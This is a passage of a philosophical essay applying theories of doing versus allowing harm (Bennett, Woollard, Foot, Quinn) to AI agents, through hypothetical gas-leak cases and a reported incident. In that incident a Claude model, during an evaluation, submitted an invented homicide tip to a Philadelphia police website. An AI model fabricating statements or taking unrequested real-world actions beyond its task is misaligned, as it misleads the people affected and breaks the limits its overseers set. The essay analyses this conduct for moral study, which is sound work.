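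Woollard, in *Most Ways I could Move*, accepts the general approach but argues that this measure fails. Moving one's head up and moving it down seem equally specific, but at a finer level of detail there may be many more ways to lower it than to raise it. The two sets of movements can therefore be equal under one description and unequal under another. Bennett had argued in his later book *The Act Itself* (1995) that we can count a person's options, because a brain has finitely many neurons and each can be in finitely many states. Woollard replies that a kick takes time, and even if a brain had finitely many states at each instant, there would be infinitely many ways of passing through them over a second, unless time is discrete.

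Her replacement describes a movement by how far each muscle lengthens or shortens at each moment. If fₙ(t) is the change in muscle n at time t during one movement, and gₙ(t) is the change during another, the distance between the two movements is

d(f, g) = √( Σₙ ∫ (fₙ(t) − gₙ(t))² dt ).

A ball of radius r contains every movement within distance r of a central one. One set of movements is larger than another if covering it takes more balls of radius r, for every sufficiently small r. Woollard can use this measure to repair Bennett's echoes. She takes the successful kicks and changes the extension of the same leg muscles by the same amount in each, so that the foot stops short of the rock. The distances between the kicks stay the same, so the set of failed kicks is exactly as large as the set of successful ones.

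Even a sound measure gives some odd results. Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, considers someone who can move in any direction on flat ground, with top speed M. The possible velocities fill a disc of area πM². Those up to half of top speed fill an area of πM²/4, so moving faster than that takes up three quarters of the disc and counts as negative. Bennett could say that three quarters is not a large enough share. But velocities above a tenth of top speed take up 99% of the disc, so by his standard the fact that someone moved faster than that is negative. He would probably accept this, since he already holds that "Henry moves" is negative and "Henry does not move" is positive.

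### Counting functions

Bennett admits that his measure leaves out behaviour that does not consist in moving, such as turning one's thoughts to something, and that he does not know how to fill the gap. He thinks this matters little in practice, because such behaviour plays a small part in human life. But nothing a language model does consists in moving, so an investigator needs another way to lay out its options. The list of functions is the obvious candidate, because it is finite, as Bennett thought the states of a brain were, and anyone can read it.

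The agent in the office building has 40 functions, and we can begin by treating each as one option. (It can also send nothing, but counting that as an option would not change the results.) In Valve, one function releases the gas and the other 39 leave the worker unharmed, so the agent does the harm. In Alarm, only one function switches the alarm off, so the agent again does the harm. In Silence, suppose that two functions would save the worker, one by messaging him and the other by sounding a siren. The other 38 would not save him, so the agent merely allows the harm. All three verdicts are definite and at least defensible.

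Now suppose the operator adds 60 functions, each of which sends an alert through a different channel, such as a pager or the lobby screen, and would reach the worker in time. The gas leaks as before, and the agent again sends nothing. But 62 of its 100 options would now have saved the worker, so by the looser standard its silence now counts as doing harm. The first 37 new functions would have been enough to change this result. The table compares this standard with Bennett's stricter one.

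| Case and list of functions | Options that avoid the harm | Verdict if a majority is enough | Verdict if one side must be far larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve, original list | 39 of 40 | Doing | Doing |
| Silence, original list | 2 of 40 | Allowing | Allowing |
| Silence, 60 alert functions added | 62 of 100 | Doing | No answer |
| Silence, 720 alert functions added | 722 of 760 | Doing | Doing |
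| Silence, 62 alert functions merged into one | 1 of 39 | Allowing | Allowing |

The stricter standard only delays the change of verdict. With 720 new functions, 95% of the options would save the worker, the same share that would not have done so in the original list.

The last row is worse for the account, because the agent there can do exactly what it could do with 100 functions. The programmer has replaced 62 of them with one called `send_alert`, which takes the channel as an input. If an account gives different verdicts on these two lists, its verdicts depend on how the programmer organised the functions, which is hardly better than depending on their names.

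An investigator could avoid this by counting possible requests instead of functions. A request to alert the pager and a request to alert the lobby screen would then be two options, however the programmer arranged the functions. But the function for messaging staff accepts any text, so it allows more different requests than all the other functions combined, and nearly all of them would be gibberish that warns nobody. By this count, the silent agent merely allows the harm, however many alert channels it has. That verdict is credible, but it is strange that it depends on how many gibberish messages the agent could send. If the operator removed the messaging function and left the agent with fixed alerts, the alerts would again outnumber the other options.

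Very short lists of options also cause trouble. Woollard mentions an almost paralysed man who can leave his finger where it is, press a button down, or press it down further. Either press calls the nurse. Two of his three options call her, so by Bennett's count he calls her by omission. Suppose an agent can only keep a gas valve shut, open it halfway or open it fully, and either opening would poison the worker. By the same count, the agent merely allows the harm when it opens the valve. Woollard thinks we can solve the problem by being more careful about which movements count as possible. For the man, this might mean including movements that his paralysis prevents. It is harder to say what an investigator should include for a program, which has no normal repertoire apart from the one its operator gives it.

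### Counting replies

Message needs a different count of the agent's options because the harm depends on what the agent writes. In one version, the worker waits for an answer and will stay outside unless the agent tells him that the room is safe.

A model builds its replies from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token replies. Replies of the same length seem equally specific in Bennett's sense, so we can give them equal weight. Even if a trillion of them would assure the worker that the room is safe, those are only one in 10³⁸ of the possible replies. Almost any other reply, including nonsense, would keep him outside, so on Bennett's account the agent does the harm.

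But the model was not equally likely to produce all of these replies. It calculates probabilities for each next token, and the surrounding program draws a token accordingly. Suppose we run the model many times on the worker's question and 70% of the samples give the false assurance. Weighted by probability, most of what the agent could have written would have sent him into the gas, so by the looser standard it merely allowed the harm. Under the stricter standard, the question has no answer at 70%, but at 99% the agent would have merely allowed the harm, so the case that the agent merely allowed the harm gets stronger as the model tells the lie more reliably.

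That result is a good reason to reject the weighting, since a person who lies habitually still does the harm his lies cause, rather than merely allowing it. But the unweighted count has little in its favor except that it gives the right answer here. Nearly all of the 10⁵⁰ replies are strings that no working model would produce, so it is odd for them to determine how the agent's reply was connected with the poisoning. Equal weighting also doesn't help with the version in which the worker goes in unless someone warns him. Hardly any of the possible strings would warn him, so the agent counts as merely allowing the harm, as it did under Donagan's test of removing its agency.

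Bennett saw that his choice of measure was open to doubt. He tried measuring options by their probability and by how hard they would be to carry out, but could not make either work. He also considered a person who telephones their accountant to stop him from giving money to a village. The call is positive if we count the ways the person could have moved. But if we count the uses they could have made of the money, and treat investing it, spending it on a swimming pool and giving it to the village as options of roughly equal size, the call is just another way of not giving. Bennett found this second way of counting natural but could not turn it into a general rule, and he allowed that people might divide up the options differently in different contexts. For human bodies, he could fall back on a measure based on physical space and time. A software agent has several lists of options, and Bennett's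 account gives an investigator no way to choose among them.

### Staying still

The case of the silent agent with 62 ways of warning the worker is similar to one in a much older objection. The encyclopedia reports two cases from Quinn. In the first, fine dust hangs in the air, and if Henry stays completely still, some of it will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement would prevent this. By Bennett's count, Henry kills Bill by staying still, though he seems merely to let him die. In the second case, any movement sets off a motion detector and an explosion that kills Bill. Most of Henry's options now lead to Bill's death, so by Bennett's count he merely allows it if he waves his arm, though he seems to kill him. Quinn adds that people's moral judgements also conflict with the count. Henry may apparently stay still in the dusty room if that is necessary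 to save five other people, but he may not set off the motion detector to save five.

In Howard-Snyder's version, from the 2002 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a camper sees a raccoon eating his food and decides not to frighten it off by ringing a nearby bell. He plainly allows it to eat. But if he were surrounded by bells, so that he couldn't move without ringing one, Bennett's account would classify his staying still as doing, even though the only difference is the number of bells.

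Bennett maintains his view. He says it is hard to construct a situation in which staying still is almost the only way to bring something about. In ordinary life, staying still is nearly always one of many ways of leaving things as they are, so people wrongly assume that someone who stays still only allows what results. He asks us to imagine that Henry strains to keep still because he wants the explosion. If Henry succeeds, his stillness feels more like doing than allowing.

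Bennett also has a case in which someone clearly does harm without moving. A woman finds herself sitting on another person's chest. Any movement would let the person breathe, but she stays still and the person suffocates. The case refutes the slogan that nobody can do anything by doing nothing, but it does not show that Bennett has explained it correctly. Howard-Snyder points out that the woman's body is pressing on the victim, whereas the camper does nothing to the raccoon. If that is why the woman kills, the number of movements open to her is irrelevant.

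The explanation from rarity is weaker for software, because an operator can easily create such cases. Adding alert functions recreates the case of the bells, and Quinn's motion detector is as easy to reproduce. Suppose a faulty controller opens the gas valve whenever it receives any command, and the agent knows this. The agent locks a door on the third floor, and the gas poisons the worker. Any of the agent's 40 functions would have released the gas, and only sending no command would have kept the worker safe, so by Bennett's count the agent merely allowed the poisoning.

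A silent agent doesn't have to exert itself either. Bennett's count and Donagan's test disagree about the silent agent with 62 alert functions. Bennett expects us to feel unsure when they disagree, but there is little reason to be unsure here, because the 60 new functions did nothing to bring the gas closer to the worker.

### The second assassin

Howard-Snyder's other objection does not depend on stillness. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor. If Sassan had hesitated, his colleague Baxter would have shot Victor, though Sassan could have turned his gun on Baxter. Nearly everything else Sassan could have done would also have ended in Victor's death, so by Bennett's count he merely let Victor die. Yet there could hardly be a clearer case of killing. Bennett can repeat that his distinction does not exactly match the one between killing and letting die, but it was supposed to capture what lies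 behind that distinction.

Bennett replied that we should ask about the time of death. Victor was going to die anyway, but he died at a particular moment, T. Most of the things Sassan could have done would have led Baxter to shoot a little later, so Sassan is positively connected with Victor's dying at T. Howard-Snyder answers by changing the case so that Victor is exposed for only a fraction of a second and Baxter is closer or has a faster gun. Baxter can then wait until it is too late for Sassan to fire and still kill Victor at T.

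Describing the death more narrowly does not help either. If we specify that Victor is killed by that particular bullet, Howard-Snyder gives Baxter a switch that fires Sassan's gun. If we specify that he is killed by Sassan, we have assumed the answer. Bennett's reply about timing is just as vulnerable in the software case. If a second model opens the boiler-room valve only after the agent has failed to respond for 30 seconds, the agent makes the poisoning happen sooner by opening it first. But an operator can remove the delay by running both models at once and opening the valve on schedule if either requests it.

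Bennett's account therefore relies on the assumption that made the counterfactual tests fail, which is that an agent's behaviour must make the difference to whether the harm occurs. Woollard's version drops this assumption. She first identifies the fact about the agent's conduct that the harm depended on, then counts options to see whether that fact is positive. The relevant fact about Sassan is that he shot Victor. Most of the ways he could have moved would not have made that true, so the fact is positive, whatever Baxter would have done. The same reasoning gives the right result for an agent that opens a valve that a second model would have opened anyway.

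However, the count no longer establishes how the agent was connected with the harm. Woollard acknowledges that she relies on our intuitive ability to pick out the relevant fact, and she offers the count as an analysis of acts and omissions, which she distinguishes from doing and allowing. The extra alert functions are also still a problem for her version. The relevant fact in Silence is that the agent sent no warning. With the original list, 38 of 40 functions would have made this true, but with the longer list only 38 of 100 would have. The fact therefore changes from negative to positive, and the omission becomes an act.

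### Bennett's moral conclusion

Bennett thinks the distinction, drawn this way, obviously has no moral weight of its own. If someone's conduct leads to a disaster, we can't blame them any less just because most of the other things they could have done would have led to it too.

Bennett then argues that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Letting someone die is a negative connection with a death, plus further features, such as knowledge or responsibility, that tend to increase blame. Killing is a positive connection with a death, with no other person's agency and no string of coincidences in between. These two conditions don't make killing worse, because nobody would excuse a man for merely hiring the killer, and coincidences matter only because they make a death harder to foresee. So if positive and negative connections are morally equal, killing and letting die are too.

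Bennett argues that killing looks worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid. A command to do something restricts us to a small range of options, all of which may be painful or expensive, while a command not to do something leaves us nearly every other option. In *Positive and Negative Relevance* (1983), Bennett adds that people more often know about the harms they bring about by acting than about those they allow. Someone who dies in a fire might have lived if any stranger had telephoned at midnight, but the strangers had no reason to call. These differences tend to accompany the distinction without being part of it, and they can be absent in a particular case, as in Silence.

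A defender of the doctrine can object that Bennett has shown only that his way of drawing the distinction lacks moral weight. Bennett himself wrote that his examples confirmed the moral neutrality of his distinction so easily that he wondered whether it was the one people had in mind. He also conceded that its lack of moral weight might be less obvious if we measured the options differently.

Woollard accepts much of Bennett's analysis but not his moral conclusion. In *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, she defends the distinction indirectly, through the duty to consider possible harms when deciding what to do. Human beings cannot consider every consequence of their behaviour, so she limits this duty to harms with some feature that makes them easy to notice. This limit might excuse an agent that overlooked a leak among thousands of sensor readings, but it does little to excuse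 one that had already predicted the poisoning.

Bennett's conclusion is most persuasive for the list of functions. The agent could already have saved the worker with one message. By the majority count, giving it 60 more ways to warn him turns its silence from an allowing into a doing, but the silence is no worse than before.

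## Tracing the harm back to the agent: Foot's sequences and Quinn's most direct contribution

On Philippa Foot's and Warren Quinn's accounts, an investigator works back from the injury through the events that actually led to it and asks what part, if any, the agent played. Removing the agent or counting its options instead requires the investigator to consider things that never happened.

### Foot's four relations

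Foot observes that we think of particular effects as the results of particular sequences. In Push, Bob shoves the boulder, which rolls down the slope and crushes Victor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes four relations an agent can have to such a sequence.

| Relation | What the agent does | Foot's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Sets the harmful sequence going | Doing |
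| Sustaining | Keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped | Doing |
| Enabling | Removes an obstacle that would have stopped it | Allowing |
| Forbearing to prevent | Leaves it to continue when the agent could have stopped it | Allowing |

At first Foot seemed to count only initiating a harmful sequence as doing harm. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, shows why this is too narrow. A rockslide sends a rock rolling down a tunnel that forks. Victim is stuck in one branch, and the other is empty. Jones reaches through a hole above the fork and pushes the rock into Victim's branch. Jones did not start the rockslide, and the rock might have killed Victim without him, but he plainly does more than let it roll. Foot later counted sustaining a sequence as well, explaining in a footnote that someone who keeps a sequence going initiates a new stage of it.

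Woollard draws a simpler test from this. An agent does harm if its behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to the harm. An agent allows harm if its behaviour is not part of that sequence but lets it continue or removes an obstacle to it.

In Valve, the agent sends a command, the program executes it, the valve opens, and the gas reaches the worker. The agent does harm because it initiates this sequence. In Silence, the sequence runs from the leak to the worker and includes nothing the agent sent. The agent forbears to prevent the poisoning, so it merely allows the harm.

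A back-up model does not change the verdict on Valve here, although it did under Donagan's test and Bennett's. If a second model stood ready to open the valve, two sequences could have poisoned the worker, but only the one that began with the agent's command did. Woollard reasons the same way about Sassan, who kills Victor because the sequence that actually ended in Victor's death began with Sassan's shot. An investigator can usually tell which sequence took place in Valve from the log, which records whose command the program executed.

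### Quinn's test

For Quinn, an agent does harm if the agent's most direct contribution to it is an action, and merely allows harm if that contribution is an inaction. One contribution is more direct than a second if the second helps explain the harm only by explaining the first.

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* illustrates this with a mountain rescue worker driving two injured men to hospital. He passes Charlie, who cannot escape from the path of a rolling boulder. Driving on is an action, but it helps explain Charlie's death only by explaining why the driver did not stop to free him. The driver's most direct contribution is therefore an inaction. If he instead pushed the boulder at Charlie to clear the road, the push would be his most direct contribution.

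This is useful for software agents because their logs nearly always show them doing something. Suppose that in Silence the agent lowers the blinds at the crucial step. That command helps explain the poisoning only by explaining why the agent sent no warning, and the same is true if it sends "wait" instead. The agent's most direct contribution is still its failure to send a warning, so it merely allows the harm. In Valve, the agent's most direct contribution is the command that opened the valve, whatever a second model would have done.

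Quinn's account has more trouble with a careful back-up than with a reckless one. In the earlier variant of Silence, a second model would have warned the worker if the agent had not responded at all. The agent's "wait" then explains why neither the agent nor the second model warned the worker. Sending "wait" looks like an action that kept help away, and Quinn tends to count such actions as doing harm. Foot would still call it allowing harm, since the agent has at most removed an obstacle to the gas.

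Critics usually complain that Quinn never explains what makes something an action. Bennett asks why failing to help should not count as one, and why pushing a boulder should not count as failing to leave it where it is. Quinn thinks the difference needs no further analysis. He may be right about people pushing boulders, but software raises less familiar cases. Suppose that every output must contain an alert field, and the agent fills it with "none". It is unclear whether the agent has sent something or withheld something. Under the existence test that Woollard applies to an agent's behaviour, the missing warning is an inaction. Writing "none" helps to explain the poisoning only by explaining why no warning went out, so it does not matter how we classify writing it.

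### The neighbour's furnace

Quinn's objection to Foot concerns a man who has always fired up his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. He never promised to do it, but he intends to keep doing it. One day five friends who live far away need rescuing. He leaves at once to save them, and the neighbour freezes to death.

Quinn thinks the man plainly allows this death. But the neighbour was not freezing before the emergency, or even in danger in any familiar sense, so there seems to have been no harmful sequence for the man to let continue. Quinn adds that if the neighbour was in danger, part of the danger was that the man might fail to act.

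Samuel Rickless replies that a threat already existed and that the man had been holding it off. The weather was getting worse, the neighbour was vulnerable to cold, and the neighbour could not light the furnace himself. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* adds that the order of events should not matter in any case. A driver who leaves Charlie on the hillside merely allows his death, whether he drives past while the boulder is rolling or several hours before it moves. The sequence has to be suitably independent of the agent, but it need not already be under way.

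Foot's defenders then have to explain what "suitably independent" means. It can't mean that the harm would have happened whatever the agent did, because then the agent could not have prevented it. They also can't stipulate that a death resulting from a failure to help always continues an earlier sequence, because, as Quinn points out, that would make inaction the basic idea after all. The stipulation would also conflict with Foot's example of the absent actor. Woollard says that the actor's omission initiates a very short sequence that spoils the performance.

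Woollard rejects an energy-based version of the missing definition, on which an agent is part of a sequence only if energy passes, step by step, from the agent to the victim. Her reason is that someone who takes a safety net from under a falling acrobat passes no energy to the acrobat. The proposal looks even less plausible for software. In Valve, the pressure in the pipe drives the gas, and the agent supplies only a signal, so the energy test would imply that the agent merely allowed the poisoning.

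The spring-loaded valve described earlier, whose lock opens once the model stops sending signals, is a version of the furnace. On Quinn's test, the model merely allows the poisoning, because its failure to signal is an inaction. Foot's test is less clear, because the facts about the valve don't determine which of two comparisons to use. If the spring and the gas pressure resemble the winter weather, the model had been holding off a threat and stopped, so it allows the harm. But a designer built the lock around the model's signals, much as a theatre plans a performance around its actor. If the model's failure to signal resembles the actor's absence, the model initiates the sequence and does harm.

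### Why Foot and Quinn think the line matters

Foot and Quinn both base the moral importance of doing and allowing on the distinction between negative rights, which are rights against interference, and positive rights, which are rights to aid or support. Foot holds that interfering with someone generally requires more justification than withholding goods or services. Interference means breaking into an existing sequence and initiating a new one, so anyone who violates a negative right does something rather than merely allowing it. Quinn agrees that negative rights are stronger, and argues that without them a person's body would not really belong to that person.

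These rights explain why the classification matters, but they do not always help an investigator classify a case. The worker has a negative right that the agent not send gas at him, and perhaps a positive right to a warning, particularly from an agent that the operator installed to watch for leaks. If he asks whether a room is safe and the agent answers falsely, it is unclear which kind of right the agent violates, because the answer both withholds information he needs and interferes with his decision about where to go.

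### A harm that passes through a reader

In Message, the gas is already in the room and cannot hurt the worker until he opens the door. The agent contributes only a sentence, and the worker opens the door himself.

Suppose that he is waiting for an answer and will stay outside without one. The agent's reply leads him to believe that the room is safe, so he opens the door and breathes the gas. We could say that the reply initiates this sequence, or that the leak began it and the reply sustains it by starting a new stage. Jones did the latter by pushing the rock, although in his case the rock moved toward the victim, and here the victim moves toward the gas. An investigator doesn't need to choose between these descriptions, because initiating and sustaining are both ways of doing harm.

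The verdict is reversed under another description. The worker was on his way to service the boiler, and only his caution kept him outside. The agent removed that caution, as someone might remove a rock from the path of a rolling vehicle. On this description the agent enables the harm, which for Foot is a way of allowing it. Her definition doesn't rule out treating a person's caution as an obstacle, so her account risks giving whichever verdict the investigator's wording suggests.

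There is some reason to prefer describing the agent as doing harm. The worker's caution consists in staying out until he is told the room is safe, and the agent did not take that caution away, as it would have if it had distracted him until he forgot to ask. He was as careful when he opened the door as when he wrote his question, but the reply gave him a false belief, and he acted on it. The reply therefore added something to the sequence rather than just removing an obstacle to it. This argument goes beyond Foot, who thought that neither "do" nor "allow" fitted the man who goes to sea in a leaky boat.

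Quinn's test gives the same result without any dispute about obstacles. The agent acted when it sent the false reply. It also failed to warn the worker, but he would have stayed outside if it had sent nothing, so the reply did more than explain why no warning came. The false reply is therefore the agent's most direct contribution, and the agent does harm rather than merely allowing it.

Now suppose that the worker will go in unless someone warns him. Foot defines sustaining a sequence as keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. By that definition, the agent's reply does not sustain the sequence, because the worker would have gone in without it. Woollard's version, on which the agent does harm if its behaviour is part of the sequence, does not depend on what would otherwise have happened. If the worker opened the door because of the reply, the reply is part of what led to the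 poisoning, even though he would have gone in out of habit anyway.

If he never read the reply, or had stopped caring about it, the agent's most direct contribution is its failure to warn him. The reply is then like the rescue worker's drive past Charlie. It took up time the agent could have used to warn him, but it had no other bearing on the death. On both accounts, the agent merely allows the harm.

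So the verdict on this version depends on why the worker went in. That can be difficult to find out, but the evidence is ordinary. His phone may show whether he opened the message before he opened the door. He may have told a colleague that the system had cleared the room, and if he survives, someone can ask him. A worker who goes in about half the time when nobody answers is also less of a problem here than he was for Donagan's test. Woollard considers a rock that would have had an even chance of killing someone without the agent's intervention. She thinks that in most such cases an agent who intervenes does harm, though this depends on how uncertain the outcome was and on whether the agent made it certain or only stopped something else from making it uncertain.

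### Does the worker's choice break the chain?

Nobody forced the worker through the door. Lawyers often ask whether a later person's choice breaks the causal chain between an earlier person's conduct and an injury. Their answers are helpful here, although the law assigns responsibility rather than separating doing from allowing.

*Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (Stark, 2025) describes the familiar legal model as having two stages. A court first finds that the defendant's conduct was a factual cause of the result, and an intervening cause may then defeat that finding. *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) argues that a causal chain breaks when the nearer causes are enough to absorb the responsibility, and not through distance alone. When we trace backwards from the injury, there is then no responsibility left to trace to anything earlier.

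Working back from the poisoning, the investigator comes first to the worker's decision to enter the room. If the worker had smelled gas and gone in for a bet, he might bear all the responsibility. But the worker in Message did not choose to breathe gas. He chose to enter a room he believed was safe, and the agent gave him that false belief. In an intermediate case, a worker smells something odd but trusts the agent's reply over his own nose. He may be partly to blame for his carelessness, but the reply is still part of the sequence that led to the harm.

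A bystander's silence is even less likely to break the causal chain. Andrew Simester, whose account Stark examines, holds that one person's failure to prevent a result cannot relieve another of causal responsibility for it. If a supervisor sees the agent's false reply and doesn't correct it, the supervisor may be at fault too, but on Simester's view the agent remains just as responsible.

Another approach is to classify the danger separately from the injury. Bennett contrasts a woman who puts people in danger by reporting them to the Gestapo with one who leaves people in danger by not lying about where they are hiding. Woollard explains that, given what the Gestapo want, making the report already puts the people in danger, whether or not anyone captures them. The officers' choice to go after them is much freer than the worker's choice to open a door, but the informer has still put them in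 danger.

### Lying and leaving a mistake alone

Suppose the worker doesn't ask anything. He misreads a gauge and writes, "Gauge is clear, going in now." The agent knows he is wrong and sends nothing. He would have made the same mistake and entered the room even if the agent had never existed. By both Foot's test and Quinn's, the agent merely allows the poisoning, just as it does in Silence.

If the agent replies "OK", an investigator needs to know how the worker understood it. If he took it as a receipt, like the tick that shows a message has arrived, it left his mistake as it was. But if he had doubts about the gauge and took the same reply as confirmation, it became one of his reasons for entering, and the agent did harm.

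The agent can do harm with a true reply, just as the informer does by telling the Gestapo the truth. If the agent knows that the alarm is broken and writes, "The alarm has not sounded", its true statement may send the worker in. Lying may be wrong for further reasons, but on these accounts the reply counts as doing harm because it is among the events that led the worker through the door.

Foot's and Quinn's accounts give different verdicts when silence conveys a message. Suppose the staff have a rule that a room is safe if the agent raises no objection within a minute. The worker announces that he is going in, hears nothing for a minute and enters. He relies on the silence as he would have relied on a reply. Foot could treat the agent like the absent actor, whose omission initiates a sequence. For Quinn, the agent's most direct contribution is still an inaction, so the agent merely allows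 the harm. Foot's verdict seems better here, because under the rule silence is a way of answering.

### A false tip to the police

A real event has much the same structure as Message. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages described the murder and had a form for submitting information.

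Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submission, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch, though the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had instructed the model not to submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

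The police found the tip in their records after Anthropic told them about it, and confirmed that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases Anthropic had found as minimal.

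Suppose the filter had missed the tip, and a detective had spent a week on it or questioned an innocent man. The detective would have chosen to do so, but because of a false statement submitted through a form meant for tips. On Foot's account, the model would have initiated the sequence, since no mistaken inquiry was already under way that it could have allowed to continue. On Quinn's account, the model's most direct contribution would have been submitting the tip, which is an action. On both accounts, the wasted week or the questioning of the innocent man would therefore be harm that the model did.

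A careful detective might have noticed that the tip referred to a description missing from the page. A detective who followed it up anyway would have been partly at fault, but submitting the tip would still have been an act rather than an omission. But the filter stopped the sequence before any investigator read the tip, so there is no misdirected investigation to classify. The model still put a false statement into the police's records, and nothing else was going to put it there.

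The event also shows why a ban on destructive submissions is hard to apply to text. Unlike a command to delete a file, a sentence in a form may or may not be destructive, depending on who reads it and what they do next.

### Processes already running

Agents also start jobs and leave them to run, for example by scheduling a command for later in the day or handing part of a task to a sub-agent, a second model that works under the agent's direction. If the job turns out to be dangerous and the agent doesn't stop it, has the agent done harm or allowed it?

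Foot's tram raises a similar question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought the driver must choose between killing one man and killing five, so letting the tram run into the five would count as killing them. Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who seems only to let the five die if he does nothing. Neither the driver nor the bystander made the tram go out of control, but the driver is in charge of it.

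Quinn discusses a case of this kind, Rescue III. You are on a train, on your way to save some people from drowning, and the train needs no help from you to keep going. You see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run so that you can reach the drowning people. Your own contribution looks like an inaction, yet Quinn believes you kill the person on the track. He therefore extends his test to include the actions of objects. The train acts as your agent by taking you where you want to go, and it crushes someone on the way. If you had some other reason for not stopping the train, and would not have minded if somebody else had stopped it, Quinn thinks you would only have let the person die.

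Suppose the agent in the office building has scheduled a purge of the gas line for three o'clock, which will fill the boiler room with gas. At five to three the worker goes in. The agent sees this and could cancel the purge, but lets it run because cancelling would put the heating behind schedule. On Quinn's extended test, the agent does harm. If it lets the purge run only because it is busy unlocking a fire door, and an engineer's cancelling the purge would not have conflicted with its goals, the agent allows the harm.

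That makes the verdict depend on why the agent didn't cancel the purge. An investigator could test this by restoring the agent to its state at five to three, cancelling the purge from outside, and seeing whether the agent schedules it again. If the agent did so repeatedly, that would suggest the purge was still serving its plan. This test resembles Foot's practical sign of what someone aims at, except that it concerns whether the purge runs, not whether the injury occurs.

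Woollard's Rolling Log objection challenges Quinn's extension. Suppose a log is rolling down a hill towards someone who cannot get out of its way. A man who did not set it rolling could stop it, but he wants it to reach the bottom so that he can use it for firewood. He wants the log to keep rolling just as the passenger wants the train to keep running, so by Quinn's reasoning he seems to kill the person. But it is more natural to say that he lets the person die for some firewood. He may be as wicked as a murderer, but wanting the log to keep rolling does not make its rolling something he does.

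A job the agent inherited is like the log. If a contractor scheduled the purge before the agent was installed, the agent seems merely to allow what the purge does, even if the purge suits it and it has permission to cancel. A sub-agent that it launched and is still directing is more like the train. Foot's account can distinguish these cases by who started the job, so it doesn't need Quinn's question about what the agent wanted. But it then has to deal with a job that was harmless when the agent started it and became dangerous later.

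### Letting oneself do harm

Philosophers discuss this problem using the example of a poisoned teapot. In the morning, Agent poisons a pot from which Victim drinks tea every afternoon. That afternoon, he will drink the tea and die unless she warns him. Poisoning the pot is plainly part of the sequence that leads to his death, but what is she doing if she keeps quiet in the afternoon?

Jason Hanna argues that by keeping quiet, Agent would be failing to prevent her earlier behaviour from becoming a killing, but would not be killing Victim. This is letting oneself do harm, and it seems to lie somewhere between doing harm and merely allowing it. If Agent can either warn Victim or save five strangers from drowning, it seems she must warn Victim. That would be surprising if her silence merely allowed his death, since people normally ought to save the larger number. But suppose five people are about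 to drink from the pot, and Agent can reach them only by driving over someone lying unconscious on a mountain path. It seems she must not do it. That would be surprising if failing to warn the five counted as killing them, since killing one is better than killing five.

Ingmar Persson describes these as two competing concerns. The self-other divide gives special importance to threats that come from one's own agency, while the present-self focus gives it to what one does now. He finds both hard to defend, because it is mysterious why the present should matter so much, and there is something self-indulgent about caring more about one's own violations of people's rights than about everyone else's.

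In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh argues that such cases are much more common than the teapot example suggests, because people often get another chance to prevent the harm after they act. Her main example is carbon emissions, but software agents get such chances all the time. Suppose the agent in the office building correctly tells the worker that the boiler room is safe, and ten minutes later, while he is still on his way, gas starts leaking there. If the agent sends no correction, he will walk into the gas because of what it told him.

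Unruh prefers to treat letting oneself do harm as an unusual kind of allowing, and to explain separately why one's own agency matters. One possible explanation is that wronging people by putting them at risk creates a special duty to protect them. She also considers treating it as doing harm, extended over time to include both the original act and the later silence. A defender of that view could explain the focus on the present self by saying that we have most control over what we do now. But she thinks our intuitions follow the order in which people create threats, not how close the threats are to the present.

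That explanation fits the poisoner better than the software agent, whose two o'clock reply was true and wronged nobody. Unruh herself thinks that Agent should save Victim first even if she hid the poison in the teapot only to keep it from someone worse. The first step seems to matter even when it is innocent, so a duty that depends on an earlier wrong can't explain every case.

Hanna's Two Buttons case is harder still. Last week, Agent started something that is about to kill five people. Five minutes ago, she pressed a button that will save them but kill someone else. A second button would undo the first, so that person would live and the five would die. Unruh points out that Agent lets herself do harm whether or not she presses the second button, so the doctrine of doing and allowing does not tell her what to do. A software agent that works through hundreds of steps can easily get into this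 position, with each correction endangering someone new.

The practical answer for an investigator is to judge each output separately. The poisoner's morning act did harm. If the agent's two o'clock reply had been false, it would have done harm too, and the later silence would have been a failure to undo it. The reply was true when the agent sent it, and the agent could not have known it would become part of the sequence. Of the agent's outputs, the silence at ten past deserves criticism, but neither Foot nor Quinn provides a category for the special responsibility that seems to come with it.

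### Does a later run inherit what an earlier run started?

Suppose the run that answered the worker ends at five past two, and a new run of the same model takes over before the leak begins. The new run reads the earlier reply in the building's message history and sends no correction. Is it letting itself do harm, or merely allowing a harm that something else started?

Unruh suggests two conditions for letting oneself do harm. The agent must be capable of doing or allowing harm, and it must persist over time in a way that lets us identify it as the agent behind both the earlier action and the later failure to prevent its harm. She thinks a government can meet these conditions even after all its members have changed. A city council that bought faulty track switches years ago, and now fails to replace them, lets itself do harm. An interest group that could have put pressure on the council, but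 had no part in the purchase, merely allows the harm.

Software poses a difficulty because several things could persist between runs. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same in both runs. But many other agents may have the same weights, and it would be absurd to say that an agent in another city lets itself do harm whenever it could correct this one's mistakes but doesn't. The weights make the two runs similar, just as taking the same course makes two engineers similar, and no one thinks that this makes one engineer responsible for the other's errors.

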